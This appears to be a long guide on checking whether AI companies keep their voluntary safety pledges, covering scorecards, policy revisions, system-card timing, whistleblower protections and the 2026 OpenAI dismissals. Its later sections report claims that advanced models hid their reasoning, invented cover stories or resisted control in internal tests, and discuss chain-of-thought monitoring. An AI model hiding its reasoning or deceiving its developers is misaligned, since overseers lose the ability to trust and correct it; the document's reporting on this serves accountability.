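In those entries, companies got zeros for quite different reasons. Adobe scored 0 on all three indicators about protecting weights, with the note "No relevant evidence found". It also scored 0 for internal red-teaming, even though the researchers found that it had tested its image generator, because they could not tell which risks the tests covered. Anthropic missed a point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights.

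Companies did not promise the White House that they would describe their security in public, so a zero for protecting weights belongs under "no evidence found". A zero for public reporting is more serious because companies did promise to publish that information. Amazon, for instance, described its adversarial testing but left out the results, which it had committed to publish.

Even then, the company may not have broken its pledge, because the July 2023 text covers only models that surpass the industry's best, and Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model whether or not it met that condition.

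A point, like a zero, can be weak evidence of whether a company kept its pledge. Anthropic made no audio or image models, so it automatically received all four points for marking audio and image content. Without those four indicators, its score falls from 24 out of 30 (80 percent) to 20 out of 26 (77 percent). Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

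Companies' own accounts of their compliance are a useful starting point, but they need checking. Wang and colleagues praise a page on which Anthropic lists its commitments next to what it has done about each. They are less impressed by Salesforce, which took credit for a programme that rewards people who find security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The scores describe the models and documents of 2024, and several of the companies have since rewritten their policies more than once. Someone assessing a company today can reuse the questions but has to answer them again.

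### Compare saved versions of a policy

Companies usually announce a new policy by describing what they have added. In less than an hour, a reader can find out what they removed by opening the old version in a web archive and comparing it with the new one in any program that highlights differences. The changes to look for are "will" replaced by "may", deleted numbers, vague references in place of named people or committees, and new escape clauses.

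Stelling and colleagues did this for two companies that changed their frameworks while the study was under way.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams test the safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted red teams unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | The same threshold without the number |
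| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | No provision about competitors | The company may weigh how much risk it adds compared with competitors |

The dates of the versions can matter as much as the wording. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, when its framework was still a draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyberattack tests. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had a good reason to drop them, but a reader who saw only the August version would not know to ask about the change.

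A comparison should also record improvements. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's updates with extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and models used inside the company. Weaker wording does not prove weaker practice, since a company may tighten its procedures while simplifying what it publishes. Neither company explained these changes well enough for outsiders to tell whether practice had weakened. Companies can explain such changes, as Anthropic did at length when it dropped its pledge to pause.

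Lists kept by outsiders are worth saving too. METR's March 2025 list shows no framework for Nvidia. Nvidia had one by December, and the later list alone would not show that the company had missed the deadline.

### Compare the release date with the system card's date

A system card helps people decide whether to use a model only if the card comes out in time. Checking this means comparing the day the public could first use the model, whatever the company calls that release, with the day the system card first appeared. If the company has replaced the file, a web archive can confirm when the original appeared.

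Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-known case. The campaign group PauseAI assembled a timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, with archived copies of the card:

- On 25 March 2025, Google made the model available to everyone under the label "Experimental", with no safety report.
- On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that there was no card because the company considered the release experimental.
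- On 16 April, Google published a card, which did not mention outside testers.
- On 28 April, Google added a mention of outside testers but did not name them.

The card was therefore 22 days late counting from the model's public release, a figure TIME also gives. Google could count it as on time because it came out with the "Preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. The label does not help Google much, because the company could hardly call the release insignificant after advertising the model at launch as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025).

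In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. Google called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Fortune. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company's answer that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model.

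People used the model for three weeks without a safety report. That alone does not prove a breach, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline in days. PauseAI has a better argument about the Seoul promise to explain how, if at all, governments are involved in assessing risks. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about this in April or in the technical reports it published up to June. It answered them in a statement in August, five months after the release.

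The check also reveals models released without cards. xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", and Nolan notes the company's argument that its own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That excuse fits the July 2023 wording of the White House commitments. In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to close such gaps by defining deployment as the moment the public gets access and publishing reports on a fixed timetable.

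A card published on time can still contain very little. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that more than 90 percent covered the technical categories, but fewer than half covered many of the safety-critical ones. After checking the dates, readers can look for the particular tests the company promised and their results.

### Grades for the frameworks themselves

A company can keep every promise in its framework if it promises very little. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, therefore graded the commitments in the twelve published frameworks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

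Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero for finding kinds of risk nobody has thought of yet. None reached 25 percent for defining how much risk the company will accept. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately high, and the researchers expected low scores in a young field. It may be fairer to compare companies with what others in the industry already promise. A framework that used the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy risk officers, board committees and internal audits from other industries. It is narrower for measuring risk, where the methods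 may not exist yet.

The scores don't measure whether companies keep their commitments. They also depend on what the graders chose to read. Stelling and colleagues place Meta (21 percent) just above Google DeepMind (20 percent), while AI Lab Watch, a site that also considers other evidence of safety work, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework from before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

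Transparency indexes measure how open companies are, which is different from whether they keep their safety pledges. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. IBM scored highest, at 95, but had not published the kind of safety framework it promised in Seoul. The index also changed its criteria and added companies between the two years, so some of the fall may not reflect companies becoming less open.

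### Where the companies stood in July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is the best place to start for a more recent overview. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best.

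Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France failed. The evidence predates the summer's break-ins, the White House Accord and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

The index grades how safely companies behave, not whether they keep their promises. Four of the nine had no safety framework: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. This counts against all four in the index, but only Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) broke a promise by not having one, because they had pledged a framework in Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed that pledge.

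The finding most relevant to pledges is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Anthropic announced its change, so that one is beyond dispute, but the others are less certain. In December 2025, METR still counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose frameworks contained conditions for halting development. Either the companies changed the text in the following six months or the institute's reviewers thought the conditions too weak to count. Anyone citing the finding against one of these companies should first compare the versions of its framework.

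The panel is also open to objection. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the more worried reviewers graded more harshly.

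The objection has more force for some grades than for others. A more optimistic panel might have been kinder about the companies' plans for controlling superhuman AI, where no company got better than a D+. But Mistral has no framework, and a different panel could not have changed that. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so a reader who distrusts the grades can still use the evidence.

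Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. Businesses that download such a model decide how to adapt and deploy it, and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also sees a risk in letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else, and argues that open models are the check on that because anyone can examine them. This is a reasonable case for judging an open developer by different safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised, where it could have made that case.

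## Gather and weigh what employees say

When a public search finds no evidence about a pledge, an employee often knows whether the company kept it. An engineer who uses an unreleased model every day knows whether the promised safeguards are switched on. A tester knows whether a two-week test ran for the full two weeks. Whoever allocates the company's chips knows how many the safety team gets, and anyone present when an executive overruled an objection can say who objected and why. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public, or even regulators, to learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards.

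When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he said that the team the company had promised 20 percent of its computing power had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Leike gave no percentage, so his remark does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but few people were in a better position to know whether it had.

Employees can also know things about testing that a system card would never mention. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. It reports that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

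### Why most employees stay silent

Employees sign contracts that forbid them to disclose confidential information, often in broad terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes his case and reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

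Shares also give current employees a reason to keep quiet. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them by staying for several years. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in unvested shares and thinks that complaining carries a 10 percent chance of dismissal. The expected cost of complaining is $300,000 before counting lost salary, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

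Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. This makes retaliation hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the firing. Sayidali and colleagues think that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will have noticed what happened.

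Loyalty can also discourage employees from speaking out. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, according to Transformer. Some probably signed out of loyalty and some to protect the value of their shares, but either motive would make a person hesitate to take a complaint outside the company. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, a researcher known for talking to outsiders may also have few places left to work.

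### From the hotline to the press

An employee who decides to speak can choose how many people will find out. The table starts with the most private channel.

| Channel | Who learns of the concern | What protects the employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal hotline | People inside the company | Company policy and, for some staff, California law | The company investigates itself |
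| Board of directors | Directors | Mainly company policy | Directors may rely on the executives for their facts |
| Regulator, attorney general or Congress | Officials, who can often keep the name confidential | Whistleblower law, if the concern fits its terms | Many broken pledges are legal |
| Outside safety researcher | Someone the company does not control | The company's permission, if it gave any | The company may treat the conversation as a leak |
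| Press or public | Potentially everyone, though a reporter can withhold the name | Little beyond the reporter's promise | Dismissal or a lawsuit |

It usually makes sense for employees to raise concerns inside the company first, because the company can fix the problem fastest, confidential information stays private, and a dated complaint becomes useful evidence if nobody acts on it. But complaining internally can still be dangerous for the employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI fired him in 2024 on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. The company accused him of leaking, but he says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

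New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes. Unlike a journalist, a regulator can demand documents. Anyone thinking of going outside the company should talk to an employment lawyer before doing so or copying any files, because taking a document may breach a contract even where reporting its contents is lawful.

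### What the law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior in the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the developer is creating a catastrophic danger or has violated SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

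*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors, or a product engineer who happens to discover the same danger.

SB 53 can protect someone who reports a broken pledge, because it requires the largest developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it. A member of a risk team who reports a breach of that framework is protected even if nobody was in danger. Employees who report a broken promise from a blog post or a separate voluntary policy do not get the same protection. This difference matters at Anthropic, which keeps its detailed promises in a separate document from the one it wrote for California.

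Federal law offers private employees much less protection. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body, and find it unclear whether the law would have protected that person. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, although New York's covers more.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect employees who report a breach of federal law, a security flaw that could let someone steal the technology, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, expressly covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley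 tried to pass the bill quickly in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects workers, contractors and former staff who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the act. It protects someone who reports a broken voluntary pledge only if breaking the pledge also broke the law. The directive also protects people who go to the press if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Each country applies it through its own law, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe.

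### Two company policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its agreements with staff. Transformer found the policy quite general, with little detail on how the company would protect anyone who used it. Reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the complaint became a dispute.

Anthropic published its policy about a year later. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for such policies, welcomed the fact that no scandal had forced the company to do so. Anthropic had already promised some protections in the October 2024 version of its safety pledge, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff would have an anonymous way to report that the company was not following the pledge, and a way to take complaints about the official in charge to the board. Anthropic also promised that no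 employment agreement would stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

Anthropic's arrangement is more useful for checking pledges, because employees can report something simply because it breaches the safety policy, and they don't have to go through the person they are accusing. But both policies are promises too, and outsiders can't see whether they work. Koch wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. OpenAI had not agreed to do so when Transformer examined its policy in late 2025.

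### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The signatories asked companies to promise four things: to make no agreements that forbid criticism over risk; to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to support a culture that tolerates open criticism; and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Six signed anonymously, including all the signatories who still worked at OpenAI.

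The letter is good evidence that fear kept people quiet, but weak evidence that any company had broken a particular safety pledge, since it contains no such accusation. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, also point out that the protections requested in the letter would themselves be voluntary, and so hard to enforce.

### David Robinson's resignation

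David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. Robinson had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so few people could know more about how OpenAI turns its promises into documents.

In a resignation essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He wanted them to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also thought researchers still lacked the science to make more capable models choose safely when nobody was watching.

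Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". He added that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. His agreement deserves extra weight because an employee gains little by conceding such a point in public. Robinson's criticism is a reason to doubt that OpenAI can keep difficult promises, but it doesn't show that the company has broken one, because OpenAI had not promised to hire aviation engineers.

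### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Its reporter later named them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

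The paper's later investigation, which appears in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what led to the dismissals. Over the summer Balesni had argued inside OpenAI that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with METR's own investigation.

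The company's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They violated clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext to punish them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders |
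| Did they leak anything? | They mishandled information, and the breach of trust went beyond what they have described | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company |
| Was the contact with outsiders improper? | OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
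| What did Wang do? | Her access to an executive's email was not in itself the problem | She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it, having asked OpenAI months earlier to remove her access |
| What explanation did OpenAI give them? | It keeps most individual cases private | Nothing in writing |

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* also quotes their request for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, and OpenAI said publicly that it never dismisses people for raising concerns.

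### Secrecy and the people outsiders hear from

OpenAI did have secrets worth protecting. A rival that learned how a new model works could copy it without paying for the research. Even when Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like an employee's, it told its own people not to discuss model architectures with them. Security is also a safety pledge, and a company that let anyone pass on its designs would find it harder to protect its models from theft. Firing a critic for leaking is therefore not necessarily retaliation.

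But a company can protect its designs and still tell staff which subjects are secret, whom they may talk to and which app to use. If the rules are vague, cautious employees will avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to them.

Outsiders also hear mostly from people who have left, and satisfied employees rarely resign in protest. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety researchers, and 10 at the first and 60 at the second think their company is breaking its word. If half of these critics leave and speak out, the public hears from 5 people at the first company and 30 at the second. Everyone who speaks out is a critic in both cases, so outsiders can tell the companies apart only by comparing the number of critics with the size of the team.

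People who stay have their own bias, because they have shares and jobs to protect. Statements from many current staff help correct for both biases. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 percent of the staff of all frontier companies. The letter shows that some people who stayed are worried too, but it does not show which pledges the companies have broken. It also does not show how many of the other employees disagreed and how many were afraid to sign.

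### Six questions for weighing testimony

1. Did the speaker see it happen? The warning about poor monitoring at OpenAI passed from employees to the New York Times, then to the lawmakers' letter and then to news reports about the letter. Details can change at each step, so look for the earliest account.
2. Are there documents? Ask for dates, names of meetings and the titles of messages. Someone who names a document runs the risk that it will prove them wrong.
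3. What did the speaker give up? Kokotajlo's willingness to lose nearly $2 million is good evidence that he meant what he said, though a sincere person can still be mistaken.
4. What does the speaker gain? A lawsuit, a new job with a competitor or a damaged reputation can all colour an account. Ask the same about the company's spokespeople.
5. Does anyone independent confirm it? Three people who heard a story from the same colleague are one source. An admission by the company is worth more than another critic.
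6. Does it concern a specific pledge? "They cut the promised test from four weeks to one" can settle an indicator. "Nobody here cares about safety" cannot, although it may suggest where to look.

Interviewers should ask employees about one indicator at a time, and ask what they saw before asking what they think of it. If an employee says that a test was rushed, the interviewer should ask how long the test normally takes, who shortened it and whether anyone objected in writing.

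### Weighing the dismissals

The October dismissals are a good case for these questions because OpenAI has made a claim specific enough to test. It says it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, but the three researchers believe it did.

Fired employees know directly what they did and what managers told them, but not why executives decided to fire them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's post saying he believes his warnings about monitoring were the reason. He reasonably infers this from the timing and from what he was working on, but he did not witness the decision.

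Neither side has published documents that settle the matter. OpenAI should have a record of any permission it gave Balesni to talk to Greenblatt, and of Wang's request to lose access to the email account. Those records, if they exist, would support important parts of the researchers' account. The disappearing messages are gone, so nobody can prove what they did or did not contain. Korbak says such messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley, so using them is little evidence of guilt.

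The researchers did not choose to lose their jobs, so their dismissal is not evidence of whether they were sincere. Their earlier criticism is better evidence, since they voiced it while they still had jobs to lose. But that criticism also counts in OpenAI's favor. Before the dismissals, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that the company allowed him to say so, and a company determined to silence him could have acted sooner.

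Both sides benefit if their version is believed. Researchers accused of leaking need an explanation that future employers will accept, and OpenAI needs its remaining safety staff and Congress to believe that it tolerates dissent. The three accounts agree, but the researchers wrote their letter together, so they are not independent sources. OpenAI's own statements confirm that it objected to how the researchers communicated with outsiders, but not that it objected to what they said about safety.

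The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI has since signed an access agreement with METR and three other organisations. The researchers' letter, and the attention it drew, may have helped to prevent a break.

The available evidence shows that OpenAI dismissed three people who had raised safety concerns, but not that it dismissed them for raising those concerns. The three say they received no written reasons. The entry for "Did OpenAI dismiss anyone for raising concerns?" should therefore read "disputed". OpenAI is largely responsible for the doubt, because it could have given them a written explanation without publishing any secrets.

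Comparing how OpenAI treated the researchers with how it treated other staff would do most to resolve the dispute. If OpenAI has also dismissed people who used disappearing messages with outsiders but had never criticised its safety work, its account becomes much more believable. If it only warned them, the researchers' account becomes much more believable. The House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They would learn more by asking how it had treated employees who broke the same rules but had raised no safety concerns.

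## See what journalists can establish

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals is unresolved partly because neither side has published its records. A reporter can sometimes establish more by obtaining documents, finding people who learned the same fact in different ways, and asking the company to respond before publication. If the story reports a breach, customers, recruits, investors and legislators learn of it, and some of them can penalize the company.

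Several sources are much better than one, but only if they are independent. Suppose three employees each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong about whether a test took place. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 percent. If all three heard about the test from the same manager, the chance is still 20 percent. Reporters often can't explain how their sources know something without revealing who the sources are, so readers should put more trust in a story that also rests on documents.

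### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, and people who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. Outsiders had heard little about the terms because almost everyone who knew them had signed.

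Sam Altman replied on X the next day in a statement that *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it would not do so if people refused to sign, and that he had not known about the provision that threatened it.

Piper published a second story on 22 May, this time with documents.

| Document | Who signed it | Why it matters |
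|---|---|---|
| Incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity | Altman | Several passages gave OpenAI sweeping power over former employees' shares |
| The agreement with the lifelong ban on criticism | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | A senior executive had approved the terms |
| Notices telling departing staff that they had to sign | Diane Yoon, then vice president of people | The threat was part of the normal procedure |
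| Exit papers dated 29 April 2024 | Lightcap | OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February, but was still using similar terms |

Business Insider compared the first document with Altman's claim that he hadn't known. His signature shows that he could have read those passages, though chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. The documents are stronger evidence against the company as a whole, because several executives had signed the terms and the company kept using them for two months after it says it noticed the problem. They do not contradict Altman's first claim, because they show that OpenAI made a threat, but not that it carried it out.

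Piper also found that OpenAI had given some people seven days to sign, although their original contracts allowed 60. When employees objected to losing their equity, the company warned that it might exclude them from future share sales. OpenAI was private, so those sales were the main way to turn shares into money.

Within days OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising to leave their vested equity alone and lift the ban on criticism. The ban remained only where the company and the employee had agreed not to criticise each other. OpenAI also removed the ban from its standard exit papers. It did not mention access to share sales in the letter.

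The story got results quickly because Piper could quote the exact terms and OpenAI could easily change them. The company also needed the goodwill of the people the terms affected, including current staff and people it hoped to hire.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The other big OpenAI investigation that month was harder to settle. In July 2023 OpenAI had promised to devote “20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years” to research on controlling AI smarter than humans. A new superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, was to do the work.

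On 21 May 2024, a few days after both leaders had left, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Kahn's sources were half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. The team got its computing power through a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. It could ask for more between revisions, but managers routinely refused. Vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

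Kahn's sources had reason to resent OpenAI, which had just disbanded the team, and they did not say how much computing power the team had received. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained publicly about a shortage. Five sources thought the shortage had worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that they had rehearsed a common story. They asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity, and Piper's reporting had just shown that the fear about equity was reasonable.

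According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

Even with a figure, the wording leaves room for argument. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and described three possible readings. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is set at 100 units, they work out like this:

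| Reading | Due in the first year | Would 1 or 2 units be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in each of the four years | 20 units | No |
| 5 percent in each of the four years | 5 units | No |
| 1 or 2 percent a year at first, and most of the rest in the fourth year | 1 or 2 units | Yes |

The third reading makes little sense as a research plan, because the team would have had to wait three years for most of its chips. But the wording does not rule it out, and on that reading OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its pledge.

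It is also unclear which total the New Yorker's percentage refers to. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing capacity it had secured by July 2023. If its capacity had since doubled, 2 percent of the new total would equal 4 percent of the old one. That is still far short of 20 percent, but a company could use the difference to dispute the figure.

In August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, and presented this as the pledge it had made in July 2023. He had some basis for this, because the original wording promised the computing power to an effort and not to a named team. But "safety efforts" can include work that the superalignment team was never meant to do, such as filtering ChatGPT's answers. The new version could still be more generous, because 20 percent of everything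 OpenAI now has would be far more than 20 percent of what it had in 2023. Outsiders would need OpenAI's definition of safety work and the computing totals it keeps private to check this pledge.

The pledge therefore calls for two answers. The answer to "Did the superalignment team receive 20 percent before OpenAI disbanded it?" is "not done", according to six sources whom the company has not publicly contradicted with figures. The answer to "Has OpenAI spent 20 percent on the problem?" is "no evidence found". One question would have been enough if OpenAI had promised a named team a stated number of chip-hours per quarter.

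### Ask every signatory the same thing

Reporters can also check a pledge without a leak, by asking each company that signed it what it has done to keep it. MIT Technology Review did this in July 2024, a year after the first White House commitments, and found some progress, with large caveats. Transformer has also asked signatories similar questions.

The method takes little effort and puts companies on the record. If a spokesperson writes that a company has assigned a team to its safety framework, an employee who knows otherwise can contradict a specific statement. One company's full answer also makes it harder for another to claim that the question was unreasonable.

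The main weakness of asking companies directly is that they tend to answer by listing things they are proud of, so narrow questions work better. "What share of your computing power went to safety research last quarter, and what do you count as safety research?" is harder to dodge than "What are you doing about safety?" The reporter should publish the answers in full and mark missing ones "no reply". Some answers will probably be missing, as the Future of Life Institute found with its own survey.

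### How to read the Axios report

Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) on 24 November 2026. The report cites more than two dozen sources but names none of them and includes no documents. Some of its claims are much more informative than others.

| Claim | Basis | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely | More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates | The worry is common enough for a reporter to hear it repeatedly, but the share of staff is unknown |
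| Models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | The same sources | This would be serious, but there is no named model, test or date to check |
| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story | Unnamed sources | The same problem applies |
| Much smarter models will be able to trick their developers | One researcher, quoted directly | This is a forecast |
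| Executives will choose profits over safety | Researchers and employees with knowledge of the models | This is a fear about future decisions, with no past decision cited |

Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, but they are spread over two large companies, and some may work at neither. A source described as "familiar with" a test may have run it or only heard about it from someone else.

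Statements from named people support the general mood but don't confirm that particular models failed particular tests. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, as he explained in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He therefore had no stake in Anthropic's share price, though he still owned shares in its rival OpenAI, his previous employer.

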